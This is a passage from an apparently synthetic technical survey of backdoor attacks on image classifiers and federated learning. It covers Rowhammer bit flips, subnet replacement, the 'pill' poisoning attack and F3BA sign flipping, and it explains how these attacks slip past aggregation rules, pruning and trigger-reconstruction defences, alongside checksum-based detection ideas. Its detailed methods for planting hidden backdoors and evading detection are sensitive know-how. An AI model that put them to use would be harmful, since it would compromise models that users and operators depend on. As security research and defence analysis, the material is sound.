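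However, most memory cells do not flip. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, found that about 0.036 per cent of the cells in one stretch of memory were vulnerable. They calculated the chance of finding a 4-kilobyte block of memory, called a page, with vulnerable cells in exactly the right places. It was close to 100 per cent for one chosen flip, 3 per cent for two and 0.003 per cent for three.

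This is a serious obstacle for attacks that concentrate on the last layer, because in a small network that layer fits into one page. On ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, the Targeted Bit Trojan needed 44 flips, but the memory could produce only one, and the attack's success rate dropped from 95.4 to 4.7 per cent. Tol and colleagues therefore limited their own attack to one flip per page, which spread the changes across the network. With ten flips among 2.2 million bits, it had a success rate of 92.7 per cent in actual memory, slightly below the 94.6 per cent they had calculated. Larger networks needed far more flips. ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 1,475, and its clean accuracy fell from 76.1 to 68.9 per cent.

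Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, argue that even this is too optimistic. Earlier designs assume that the attacker can flip only the chosen bits, but Rowhammer also flips other vulnerable bits in the same page, and their positions differ from chip to chip. They repeated OneFlip on memory modules from three manufacturers. With ResNet-20, it performed well on the module with the fewest vulnerable cells, but on the module with the most, the success rate was 66.7 per cent and clean accuracy was 64.2 per cent. With VGG-16, a larger network, clean accuracy fell to between 52.5 and 75.2 per cent. An attack designed to flip one bit can therefore flip many in practice, including some in exponents.

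ROBBIN counts the unwanted flips as part of the change and searches for combinations that still produce a backdoor. It succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on all three modules, but it needed 70 to 86 flips for an 8-bit ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 for an 8-bit VGG-16. The trigger again contributed a good deal, since it worked 62 per cent of the time on the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 49 per cent on the 32-bit version without any change to the weights.

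Roy and colleagues, who made the comparison, designed a competing attack, but they used the same memory measurements, trigger size and trigger position for every method. Tol and colleagues had found that stray flips did little harm to 8-bit models, and measured a clean accuracy of 89.0 per cent after their attack on their own hardware. Roy and colleagues tested the same attack and measured an average of 80.4 per cent. Differences between the chips may explain the gap, which would support Roy and colleagues' point that success on one device is poor evidence about another.

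The table lists the main results. Only the figures for Tol and colleagues and Roy and colleagues were measured on the stated network after bits were flipped in real memory.

| Attack | Network and data | Flips | Attack success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84 | 91.9 | 91.9 → 82.3 |
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 413 | 93.2 | 91.9 → 89.1 |
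| Bai and colleagues, one chosen image | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.37 on average | 100 | Loss of 0.09 points |
| Bai and colleagues, added trigger | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3.4 on average | 95.6 | Loss of 0.05 points |
| Bai and colleagues, faint trigger | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 94.1 | 94.8 → 94.7 |
| Bai and colleagues, faint trigger | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 10 | 95.2 | 69.5 → 68.6 |
| Tol and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.7 | 91.8 → 89.0 |
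| Li and colleagues | Several networks, four datasets | 1 | 99.6 on average | Average loss of 0.06 points |
| Roy and colleagues | 8-bit ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 70–86 | About 90 | 90.7 → 85.4 |
| Roy and colleagues | 8-bit VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 201–434 | Above 90 | 93.6 → 91.4 |

### Why aggregation rules miss a flipped bit

Suppose a flip adds an error $e$ to the server's stored model $w_t$, where $e$ is zero for every weight but one. The clients receive $w_t + e$ and train from there. If client $k$ ends up with the weights $v_k$, its update is $\Delta_k = v_k - (w_t + e)$. The server then computes

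$$w_{t+1} = (w_t + e) + R(\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_n),$$

where $R$ is the aggregation rule. Krum, the median and clipping all limit what comes out of $R$, but the error is outside it. Comparing clients with one another does not help either, because they all started from the same altered model.

If the flip hits one client's update while the server holds it in memory before aggregation, the error is inside $R$. A median would then discard the outlying value, but a server that looks for malicious clients might flag an honest one.

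Testing the model's behaviour can help when flipped bits noticeably worsen its performance. In the voting scheme of Andreina and colleagues, clients test each new global model. They would have a fair chance of noticing a loss of ten percentage points, as in the 84-flip attack, but a loss of 0.06 points would probably be too small to distinguish from the ordinary changes between rounds.

### Checking the stored weights

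Checking the bits directly avoids this problem. A checksum is a short number computed from all the bits of a file. Changing even one bit changes a cryptographic checksum, so one flip is as easy to detect as a million. A stored model should not vary at all between authorised changes, so the server does not have to decide how much variation is normal, which it must do for client updates.

The check has to cover the copy that the machine is using. Rowhammer changes the weights in working memory and leaves the file on disk intact, so an auditor who loads a fresh copy from disk will examine a clean model. Roy and colleagues point out that reloading the model removes the backdoor for the same reason. This works only if the machine reads the file from disk again. Tol and colleagues note that an operating system often keeps a recently used file in memory and, because it does not detect the flip,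 supplies the altered copy to the next program that opens the file.

A stored reference copy takes as much space as the model, but it lets the server find and restore changed weights. A federated server has to update both the checksum and the reference copy after every round. If a flip occurs before the server computes the new checksum, the checksum will match the altered model. To catch this, the server could keep the previous model and the updates, repeat the aggregation on a second machine and compare the results. With plain averaging, this would work even under secure aggregation, since the calculation needs only the sum of the updates. These arrangements follow from how checksums work, but the experiments described here did not test them on a federated server. They protect only against tampering after aggregation, so the checksum will still match if a malicious client's update has already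 put a backdoor into the model.

Other defences work while the model runs. Some memory has error-correcting codes, which are extra bits that let the hardware repair small errors, but Rakin and colleagues and Tol and colleagues both cite Rowhammer attacks that get around them. Tol and colleagues also tested defences designed for neural networks. Neither reconstructing the weights at run time nor training them to form clusters stopped their attack. Encoding the weights so that the system can check them took too much computation, and training the network to use two-valued weights significantly reduced its accuracy.

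A defence may still force the attacker to flip more bits. One method designed against bit flips reduced the success rate of the 12-flip attack with the faint trigger from 94.1 to 86.6 per cent, and the attacker needed 43 flips to raise it to 93.2 per cent. The defence also lowered clean accuracy from 94.8 to 88.6 per cent, a larger loss than the attack caused on the undefended model.

Roy and colleagues suggest keeping model weights out of memory pages known to contain vulnerable cells. On one module, this restored clean accuracy to 91 per cent and cut the attack's success rate to what the trigger achieved by itself. The amount of memory excluded depends on the chip, since between 7.1 and 60.9 per cent of the pages on their three modules were vulnerable. Excluding only the worst pages would leave more memory usable, but they have not tested the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

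Even a perfect check on a model's weights would miss changes to the program code that runs the model. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a bit in that code. The attack was meant to ruin the model's predictions rather than plant a backdoor, but it evaded the known defences because they examine the model and not the code.

### An attack on the server through its clients

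Rowhammer normally requires running a program on the victim's machine, which is difficult when that machine is a well-protected federated server. In *Remote Rowhammer Attack using Adversarial Observations on Federated Learning Clients*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2025) ask whether the clients' updates could cause the repeated memory access that Rowhammer needs. Their attacker controls none of the clients, but plays sounds near their microphones or places patterns in front of their cameras so that honest training keeps changing the same weights.

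The target is a system in which clients send only the largest 0.1 or 0.05 per cent of the entries in their updates. If these entries belong to the same weights each time, the server keeps writing to the same places in memory. Yuan and colleagues measured this with the repeated update rate. With $U_t$ for the set of weights updated at step $t$,

$$\text{RUR} = \frac{\sum_t |U_t \cap U_{t+1}|}{\sum_t |U_t|}.$$

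A rate of 70 per cent means that seven in ten of the updated weights also appear in the next update. In simulations with three speech-recognition models and one image classifier, the attacker reached rates of 63.1 to 76.0 per cent when clients sent 0.1 per cent of the entries, and 53.7 to 60.8 per cent when they sent half as many.

Yuan and colleagues say that the attack flips bits in the server's memory, but their evidence for this is an estimate. On a separate test bench, they measured how many times a memory row must be accessed before bits in neighbouring rows flip, and took about 240,000 as the average threshold. They then multiplied the repeated update rate by the largest number of updates the memory could receive in 64 milliseconds, the time between two refreshes of its charges. At 0.1 per cent, the image classifier exceeded the threshold, with $0.633 \times 444{,}000 \approx 281{,}000$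 accesses, while the three speech models stayed below it. Two of the speech models exceeded it at 0.05 per cent.

The factor of 444,000 is an upper bound based on memory bandwidth alone, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out network and processing delays. The simulations used 20 to 50 clients. Fifty clients would each have to send almost 8,900 updates to deliver 444,000 in 64 milliseconds. In ordinary federated averaging, a client sends one per round. The figure of about 70 per cent is therefore evidence that outsiders can steer which weights clients update, but much weaker evidence that a working server would suffer bit flips.

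The experiment did not implant a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues state that the attacker cannot control which memory rows flip and that the effects may be temporary. A backdoor requires flipping particular bits, as the hardware tests above showed, so uncontrolled flips would more plausibly damage the model or have no noticeable effect. The method leaves a trace that a local Rowhammer attack does not, because the server receives the updates that cause the repeated writes. The server could measure how much the updates overlap, but honest clients may also keep updating the same important weights, and the false positive rate of such a test is unknown.

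### Whether later training would erase the flip

All the bit-flip backdoors above target models that have finished training. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) study Rowhammer faults during training, but those faults alter the feature maps, the intermediate values that a network computes from an input, not the stored weights. In federated learning, clients compute these values, so any resulting backdoor would reach the server in an ordinary update. How long a flipped weight would survive in a federated server's model can therefore only be inferred.

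The error remains in the stored model until clients' updates move the weight back, which they do only to the extent that the error makes the model worse on the clients' own data. The updates would strongly correct a flip that lowers accuracy by ten points, but would barely correct one that lowers it by 0.06 points. If this is right, the flips that are hardest to notice also take the longest to disappear.

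Larger errors also take longer to repair. The 8-bit flip from 5 to −123 moved a weight by 1.28. In the earlier example with ten clients, a typical entry in an honest update was 0.001, so a full repair would take 1,280 rounds even if every client's update moved the weight in the right direction. Honest clients might correct a harmful weight faster, but a norm limit would restrict their corrections just as it restricts an attacker's changes. Many training methods also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With a common setting that removes 0.005 per cent per step, halving a weight takes about 14,000 steps.

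The backdoor could fail long before training restores the altered weight. The attacker tuned the trigger to particular neurons, and further training changes what those neurons respond to. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw their backdoor's success rate decline over later rounds, but their attack altered the whole model, so the result may not apply to an attack that changes a single weight.

The outcome also depends on which copy of the model the attacker changes. A server may train in 32-bit floating point and convert each finished version to 8 bits for use on phones. A flip in the converted copy never enters training, so honest clients cannot correct it, but it disappears when the next version replaces that copy.

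## Replacing a narrow subnetwork

Most bit-flip attacks search the weights of one particular model for the few worth changing. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents the Subnet Replacement Attack, which avoids this search. The attacker trains a very small backdoor network in advance and writes it over part of the victim's model. This changes more weights than a few bit flips do, but it works on a model whose weights the attacker has never seen.

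### A chain that responds only to the trigger

An image classifier passes a picture through successive layers of neurons. In convolutional layers the neurons form channels, each of which scans the picture for one kind of pattern. The attacker picks one channel or neuron in every layer except the last. Together they form a chain that leads from the picture to the layer just before the class scores. The attacker then trains a separate network with the shape of this chain. If $s(x)$ is its output for a picture $x$, and $T(x)$ is the same picture with the trigger added, the training minimises the average of

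$$s(x)^2 + \lambda\,\bigl(s(T(x)) - a\bigr)^2.$$

The first term pushes the output towards 0 for ordinary pictures. The second pushes it towards a large number $a$, such as 20, when the trigger is present, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

To install the chain, the attacker replaces the original weights along the chosen path with the chain's weights and sets every weight between the path and the rest of the network to zero. The chain's output is connected to the target class with a weight of 1 and to all other classes with a weight of 0. The chain adds about 0 to the target class's score for an ordinary picture and about 20 for a triggered one, and 20 is usually enough to decide the classification. The rest of the network works as before, except that it has lost one channel per layer.

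### Why the attacker needs only the architecture

The chain receives the picture directly, and once the attacker has cut it off, no other neuron can influence its output. It therefore produces the same output in every model with the same arrangement of layers, or architecture, whatever the other weights are. The attacker needs to know the architecture to give the chain the right shape and write it to the right places. To show this, Qi and colleagues trained ten models of each architecture on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and attacked all ten with the same chain. The attacker also needs pictures similar to the victim's to train the chain, about 20,000 in the ImageNet tests, but the pictures don't need labels.

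The attacker does not know how large the victim's class scores are, so the chain's output may be too small to outweigh them. In one chain for MobileNet-V2, a compact network, the outputs for ordinary and triggered pictures differed by less than 0.1. Qi and colleagues solve this by multiplying the output by 100 and subtracting a constant. A larger multiplier raises the attack success rate, but it can also make the network misclassify ordinary pictures as the target class.

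A malicious client in federated learning gains little from an attack that doesn't require knowing the model's weights, since it receives them anyway. Such an attack is more useful to someone who tampers with models on many people's devices, because one prepared subnetwork fits every model with the same architecture.

### The cost in accuracy

The table gives the median results of ten runs for each network. On CIFAR-10 each run attacked a different model, while on ImageNet each run replaced a different, randomly chosen path in the same model.

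| Network and data | Attack success rate (%) | Median loss of clean accuracy (points) | Largest loss in ten runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Wide-ResNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 3.45 | 65.45 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 9.37 | 19.30 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 99.9 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 100.0 | 5.68 | 18.35 |
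| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 99.9 | 13.56 | 32.91 |

The attack nearly always works, but it is easy to notice on narrow networks because their accuracy drops. Removing one channel from a layer of 64 or more, as in VGG-16, does little harm, but a compact network has fewer channels, so losing one matters more. Accuracy also falls if the chain reacts to ordinary pictures, and the size of the drop depends on which path is replaced. On ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 lost 7.8 points of accuracy with the best of the ten paths and 32.9 with the worst. An attacker who cannot see the weights cannot tell in advance which paths will do less damage.

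One channel per layer was enough in most of these tests. In *Subnet Replacement*, a shorter account of the attack, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2021) widened the chain to two channels in six of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. The chain still made up less than 0.05 per cent of the model. Across ten models, the attack succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time on average and clean accuracy fell by 0.31 percentage points.

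That share leaves out the weights that the attacker sets to zero. The convolutional layers of a standard VGG-16 hold about 14.7 million weights. A chain of one channel per layer has 135 of them (0.001 per cent), but isolating it from the rest of the network means setting about 70,600 others (0.5 per cent) to zero.

Because the chain is narrow, it is also limited in which triggers it can recognise. A small square patch is easy to recognise. When the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole picture, Qi and colleagues used three channels per layer and still had to choose between a working backdoor and an accurate model. On ImageNet, an attack with a 92.4 per cent success rate reduced VGG-16's clean accuracy from 73.4 to 63.0 per cent. When they adjusted the chain to keep accuracy at 70.2 per cent, the success rate dropped to 18.0 per cent. A trigger that had to work in real scenes was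 also harder to recognise. With two channels per layer, the attack succeeded on 75 per cent of 28 test photographs and lowered clean accuracy to 67.2 per cent.

### Pruning and other tests of the finished model

Pruning means removing parts of a network that seem to contribute little. Fine-Pruning, a defence against backdoors, measures how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer is on clean data, removes the least active ones and then retrains the network briefly. It relies on the backdoor using neurons that are inactive until the trigger appears.

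Qi and colleagues tried the pruning defence on two VGG-16 models with the same trigger, letting it remove up to 95 per cent of the neurons. The attack success rate dropped from 100 per cent to zero in the model whose backdoor came from poisoned training data, but rose from 97.8 to 99.0 per cent in the model with the replaced chain. Clean accuracy fell by about 20 points in both. The chain survived because only its final output has to be near zero on ordinary pictures. Its channel in the last convolutional layer can be active all the time, so a test of activity in that layer would not be expected to single it out.

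Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model, also failed. In the model trained on poisoned data, it found a small pattern that matched the real trigger. In the model with the chain, it found a large pattern resembling a bird, the target class, much like the one it found in a clean model. Qi and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network masks the signal from such a small chain. A third method, STRIP, examines inputs while the model is running by blending each one with other pictures and checking whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. It caught 89.3 per cent of the triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 10 per cent, but did much worse with more complicated triggers.

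The most distinctive trace in the weights is a path whose connections to the rest of the network are all exactly zero, and none of these three methods checks for it. A simple search of the stored model should find it. The attacker could leave small non-zero values instead, but ordinary features would then leak into the path and might activate it. A checksum would also reveal the replacement, provided it covers the copy in memory, because Qi and colleagues also showed how to alter a model while it loads and leave the file on disk unchanged.

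### From a stored model to a client's update

A malicious client could try to install such a chain through its update, but doing so in a single round would be conspicuous. If the 70,600 cut weights have a typical size of 0.02, setting them to zero requires a change with a norm of $0.02 \times \sqrt{70{,}600} \approx 5.3$, compared with 1 for an honest update in the earlier example. The attacker would still have to scale up this change so that it still has an effect after averaging.

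In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) spread the change over many rounds. They call the small subnetwork a pill and use it to strengthen existing attacks on federated learning. Their attackers control several clients, usually a fifth of the total.

The attackers first choose the pill by picking a random channel in the first layer, then following the connections with the largest total weight from layer to layer, because large weights tend to matter most to the model. The pill includes one neuron per class from the last hidden layer, so it can influence every class score. The attackers may keep the same pill throughout training, choose a new one every round, or replace it only if it fails to take hold in the global model.

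Next, they run an existing attack but keep only the part of its result that falls inside the pill. For the rest of the update they need something that looks honest, so they train normally on the data of the clients they control and average the results. If $\tilde\Delta$ is this average and $p$ is the poisoned part, the malicious update starts out as

$$\Delta = M \odot p + D \odot z + (1 - M - D) \odot \tilde\Delta.$$

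Here $M$ marks the pill's weights with ones and all others with zeros, $D$ does the same for the connections between the pill and the rest of the network, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The term $z$ moves these connections towards zero, keeping each round's change within the range of an ordinary update.

Finally, the attackers adjust the update's size in two steps. They shrink the pill and enlarge the honest part until the whole update is as close in direction to the estimated honest average as their own clients' honest updates are. They then rescale the whole update until its distance from that average is also within the range of those updates. Both steps stop early if they reach a set limit or no longer help.

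Going by the layer sizes that Guo and colleagues list, the pill contains 278 of the roughly 140,000 weights in their small network for Fashion-MNIST, or 0.2 per cent. The attackers also weaken the pill's connections, which number about 15,200, or 11 per cent. In the larger network for CIFAR-10, a simplified AlexNet, the pill has less than 0.01 per cent of the weights and its connections about 1 per cent. A server that counts altered weights would therefore find many more than the pill contains, but it would first have to distinguish these alterations from honest changes to the same weights.

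### Tests against nine aggregation rules

Guo and colleagues added the pill to four attacks. One reverses the direction of an honest update. The other three, called Trim, Krum and Min-Max, calculate harmful updates meant to pass particular checks. Across tests of plain averaging and eight defences, the pill more than doubled the model's error rate on average, and the largest increase was about sevenfold. On Fashion-MNIST, with ten malicious clients among 50 and Multi-Krum as the defence, adding the pill to the reversal attack raised the error rate from 10.8 to 76.4 per cent.

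Only the CIFAR-10 tests included all nine rules. The table shows error rates from those tests with IID data and six malicious clients out of 30. For each rule, it gives the highest error that any of the four attacks achieved, first in its original form and then with the pill. Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90 per cent.

| Rule | No attack (%) | Worst original attack (%) | Worst attack with pill (%) |
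|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 48 | 89 | 85 |
| Multi-Krum | 50 | 58 | 92 |
| Median | 55 | 62 | 80 |
| Trimmed mean | 45 | 51 | 69 |
| Bulyan | 46 | 56 | 77 |
| FLTrust | 48 | 54 | 89 |
| FLDetector | 49 | 80 | 90 |
| FLAME | 49 | 52 | 87 |
| DnC | 44 | 51 | 54 |

FLTrust gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as an update the server computes from its own small dataset, and FLDetector checks whether each client's updates are consistent from round to round. Both failed almost completely, as did Multi-Krum. The attackers had matched the distances and directions of honest updates, and Multi-Krum computed nearly the same distance scores for malicious and honest clients.

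The rules that compare values for one weight at a time did better than Multi-Krum, but error still rose by about 24 to 31 percentage points above the no-attack level. These rules limit how far a weight can move in one round, but here a fifth of the clients kept pushing the same influential weights. DnC, which looks for outliers along the direction in which updates differ most, came closest to stopping the attacks. With non-IID data, its error reached at most 58 per cent, up from 46 per cent without an attack.

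These figures favour the attacker because Guo and colleagues tried six schedules for keeping or replacing the pill and reported the most effective one, which a real attacker would have to guess in advance. With five malicious clients among 50 on Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean kept the error to at most 15.0 per cent with IID data, compared with 10.7 per cent without an attack. The pill can also weaken an attack. On MNIST, the original Min-Max attack raised the error under Bulyan to 73.1 per cent, but the version with the pill raised it to only 27.3 per cent.

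The attack's success does not depend entirely on which weights are chosen. When the attackers followed the smallest connections instead of the largest, the attack did worse in about three-quarters of the comparisons, but it beat the original attacks just as often.

### A defender who knows the method

Guo and colleagues also designed a defence, DSTrust, for a server that knows how the pill works. The server trains on its own small dataset to obtain an update $\Delta_s$, and gives client $i$ the weight

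$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_s)}{\|\Delta_i - \Delta_s\|}\right).$$

DSTrust gives an update more weight if it is close to the server's update and has a similar direction. On Fashion-MNIST with IID data, the Trim attack with the pill raised the error from 10.9 to 62.9 per cent, while the other three attacks left it between 12.9 and 16.7 per cent. With non-IID data, the error again reached about 63 per cent under Trim and rose to 32.7 per cent under Min-Max, but stayed near 13 per cent under the other two. Guo and colleagues conclude that DSTrust fails, but it fails mainly against Trim.

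DSTrust is also a weak test of what an informed defender could do, because it combines two measures that the attackers already control and does not use what the server knows about the shape of the pill. Guo and colleagues argue that a defender can hardly guess the random starting point, but the first layer has only 30 channels in one of their networks and 48 in the other. The server has the same global model as the attackers, so it could run the search from every starting point and compare clients' updates on each candidate pill separately. Guo and colleagues say that a search takes much less computation than a round of local training. An attacker could respond by using a different search rule, and nobody has yet shown that malicious updates would stand out within the pill. Still, this would be a more direct test than DSTrust, and it would take less computation than checking every weight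 individually, which Guo and colleagues consider impractical.

### Raising errors is not planting a backdoor

All the pill results are error rates. The four attacks are designed to make the model wrong as often as possible, which a backdoor must avoid. A server that tests the global model would quickly detect an error rate of 76 per cent, even if every update had passed its checks.

The extended version of the paper adds two experiments that come closer to backdoors, but neither uses a trigger. Guo and colleagues call the first a targeted attack, but the attackers change all their training labels and the result is again an overall error rate, which rose from 12.5 to 89.7 per cent under the median with IID data. The second uses Neurotoxin, a method for making backdoors last longer, to raise errors instead. The pill did better in 24 of 28 comparisons, but this is little evidence about Neurotoxin's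 performance in its intended use.

A pill carrying a backdoor should still evade checks of distance and direction, since these depend only on the numbers in an update. It is less clear whether a working backdoor would fit inside the pill. The chain in the Subnet Replacement Attack needs precise weights and complete isolation, while the pill enters the model gradually, after the attackers have shrunk it and the server has combined it with honest updates. But honest training would probably do less to undo a backdoor than to undo an attack that raises errors, as with the flipped bits.

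### Hiding a backdoor in redundant neurons

*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated attack that does plant a backdoor in selected neurons. The attacker controls a single client and, unlike attackers using the pill, looks for neurons that matter little to the main task. Large networks have many such neurons, whose weights barely change during training.

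The attacker watches the global model for several rounds and records the largest change in each neuron's weights. The attacker treats neurons with small changes as redundant and selects those that can do most to push triggered inputs towards the target class. The attacker then trains the local model normally, freezes everything except the selected neurons and retrains those to carry the backdoor.

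Two further techniques make the backdoor last. While constructing it, the attacker trains the selected neurons to be less sensitive to other clients' data, using random noise in place of the data the attacker cannot see. Afterwards, the attacker increases the weights along the paths that respond most strongly to the trigger.

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on models that diagnose eye disease, recognise faces, predict loan status and detect malicious comments. Its success rate exceeded 90 per cent on the eye disease and face recognition tasks when they selected about 10 per cent of the neurons. On the loan data, their attack reduced accuracy on the main task by 4.3 per cent, compared with about 21.3 per cent for an earlier attack that altered the whole model. The attack also worked on four existing federated learning platforms, including TensorFlow Federated.

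Ten per cent of the neurons is much more than one channel per layer, but the way the attacker selects them creates a recognisable pattern, in which weights that barely moved for many rounds suddenly change in one client's update. The server has the same history of global models as the attacker, so it could also identify these neurons and watch for such changes. However, it would need to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents, and it might also flag honest clients with unusual data.

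Fine-Pruning weakened this backdoor in redundant neurons, but Shi and colleagues found that it lowered performance on the main task too much to be worthwhile. Adding noise for differential privacy had the same drawback. Krum, Multi-Krum and three other robust aggregation methods had only a limited effect. One likely reason for the drop in performance from Fine-Pruning is that it selects neurons by how active they are, while the attacker selects them by how little their weights change. A neuron can stop changing because it has already learned something useful, so a server may have to remove many valuable neurons before it reaches those with the backdoor.

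## Flipping the signs of one per cent of the weights

Shi and colleagues' attacker selects whole neurons that have stopped changing, whereas the attacker in Fang and Chen's *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) selects individual weights. In their Focused-Flip Federated Backdoor Attack (F3BA), a malicious client reverses the signs of up to 1 per cent of the weights and then trains the model on pictures with and without the trigger. F3BA got past most of the defences they tried. Their experiments suggest that the trigger, which the attackers adjust to suit the model, contributes more to this success than the small number of flips.

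### Choosing, flipping and training

The attacker first scores each weight by its importance to the normal task. If a weight was $w_{t-1}$ in the previous global model the attacker received and is $w_t$ now, its score is

$$S = (w_t - w_{t-1})\,w_t.$$

The score is positive for a weight moving away from zero and negative for one moving towards it. The idea comes from research on pruning. If all weights started at zero, training would have to move the important ones away from it, so a weight moving back towards zero is probably dispensable. The candidates for flipping are the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of weights in each convolutional layer and 0.1 per cent in each fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

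The attacker then goes through the layers in order and gives each candidate the sign that strengthens the network's response to the trigger. For example, if the trigger raises one of a neuron's inputs by 1 and the weight on that input is −0.2, the trigger lowers the neuron's total by 0.2. Flipping the weight to +0.2 makes the trigger raise the total by 0.2 instead. Candidates that already have the right sign stay as they are, so less than 1 per cent of the weights change sign, perhaps about half a per cent.

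One per cent of the weights is still a large number by the standards of bit-flip attacks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so one per cent is about 110,000 candidates for flipping. The Targeted Bit Trojan uses 84 flips.

In the last step, the attacker trains the model to minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}(v) + \lambda\,L_{\text{trigger}}(v) + \alpha\,\|v - w_t\|^2,$$

where $v$ stands for all the client's weights and $w_t$ for those of the global model. The first term keeps ordinary predictions correct, the second ties the trigger to the target class, and the third keeps the client's model close to the global one. Fang and Chen give two reasons for this step. The flips make the network react strongly to the trigger but do not link that reaction to a particular class, and an update with only the flips would look quite different from an honest one. Flipping the signs after training instead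 of before it lowered the success rate, especially on the larger dataset.

F3BA flips the signs of only 1 per cent of the weights, but training changes nearly all of them. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes F3BA as modifying only the least important weights, which is true of the flips but not of the whole update. A server could not detect the attack by counting the non-zero entries in each update.

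The server may still be able to detect the flips. The lowest scores go to weights that are large, shrinking quickly or both. A flipped weight of 0.2 would come back as roughly −0.2, while honest training would usually move it only slightly. The server knows the current weights, so it could count how many sizeable ones have changed sign in each client's model. None of the defences Fang and Chen tested makes this check, and its false positive rate is unknown. The check would also be less useful against a version of F3BA that flips only tiny weights, which can easily change sign during honest training.

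### A trigger fitted to the model

The trigger is a square of three by three pixels on CIFAR-10 and four by four on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Its position is fixed, but the attacker adjusts its pixel values to maximise

$$\|\sigma(z(x')) - \sigma(z(x))\|^2.$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary picture, $x'$ is the same picture with the trigger, $z$ is the calculation in the network's first layer, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns the result into the layer's output. The attacker looks for the trigger that changes the first layer's output most. Different pixel values may require different signs, so the attacker repeats the flips in the first layer after each adjustment to the trigger.

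The target class does not appear in this formula, so F3BA's trigger is designed only to be easy for the network to detect. The network must still be trained to associate it with the target class, whereas the triggers in some bit-flip attacks could steer even an unaltered model towards that class. A trigger that is easy to detect should be easier to learn and may require smaller changes to the weights. If so, optimising the trigger makes the update less suspicious, even though the trigger is never sent to the server.

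Each attacker optimises a separate trigger, and Fang and Chen test the global model with the average of all the triggers. The attackers do not have to share their triggers, because each of the four on its own had a success rate above 98 per cent on both datasets after 100 rounds of plain averaging.

### The setting and the baselines

Most tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and non-IID data with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0. The CIFAR-10 model had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the Tiny-ImageNet model was ResNet-18. Fang and Chen compared F3BA with Neurotoxin, which avoids the weights that honest clients change most, and with the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger.

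On Tiny-ImageNet, F3BA succeeded against Bulyan, sign voting and a detector called DeepSight, while DBA and Neurotoxin failed against all three. DBA's failures are weak evidence that the defences work, because it also failed against plain averaging in the same setting. Experiments with DBA usually have all the attackers take part in every round. Fang and Chen considered this unrealistic and had the server select clients at random. Dao and colleagues attribute DBA's weakness under random selection to the attackers no longer all taking part together.

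DBA may also owe much of its reputation to the number of attackers. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) used 875 training runs to separate the effect of adding attackers from that of splitting the trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. With the same attackers and equal tuning for the split and unsplit triggers, splitting changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. F3BA's lead over DBA is therefore weak evidence that sign flips are hard to detect.

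F3BA also needs to control a reasonable share of the clients. When four of the 100 clients were attackers and 40 clients took part in each round, its success rate after 100 rounds of plain averaging was 75.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 60.1 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 24.4 and 30.1 per cent for DBA.

Defences that clean up the global model after aggregation did not stop F3BA. Two use distillation, in which the server trains the new global model to imitate the clients' combined predictions on unlabelled data. In the third, clients rank the channels of the last convolutional layer by activity and the server prunes some of them. All three attacks got past these defences on CIFAR-10, but only F3BA did on Tiny-ImageNet. Fang and Chen conclude that the pruning missed the weights important to the backdoor and removed some that were important to the main task. F3BA also got past SparseFed,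 which limits how many weights can change in each round.

### Why Bulyan required smaller weights

The default version of F3BA failed against Bulyan because its flips were too large. Suppose one weight has just fallen from 0.21 to 0.20 and another from 0.0012 to 0.0010. Their scores are −0.002 and −0.0000002, so the attacker prefers to flip the first, which changes it by 0.40. That change is far outside the range of honest updates, so Bulyan excludes the flipped value when it compares individual weights.

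Fang and Chen therefore ranked weights by the absolute value of the score, which favours small weights that have barely moved. The attacker now prefers the second weight, which changes by only 0.002 when flipped and could pass for an honest change. They also increased $\alpha$ to keep the whole update closer to the global model. The table shows how this version performed when the server assumed four attackers.

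| Attackers among 20 clients | CIFAR-10: success after 50 / 100 rounds (%) | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy after 100 rounds (%) | Tiny-ImageNet: success after 50 / 100 rounds (%) | Tiny-ImageNet: clean accuracy after 100 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 / 10.4 | 66.3 | 1.1 / 10.0 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 37.2 / 61.2 | 63.3 | 39.8 / 92.5 | 25.7 |
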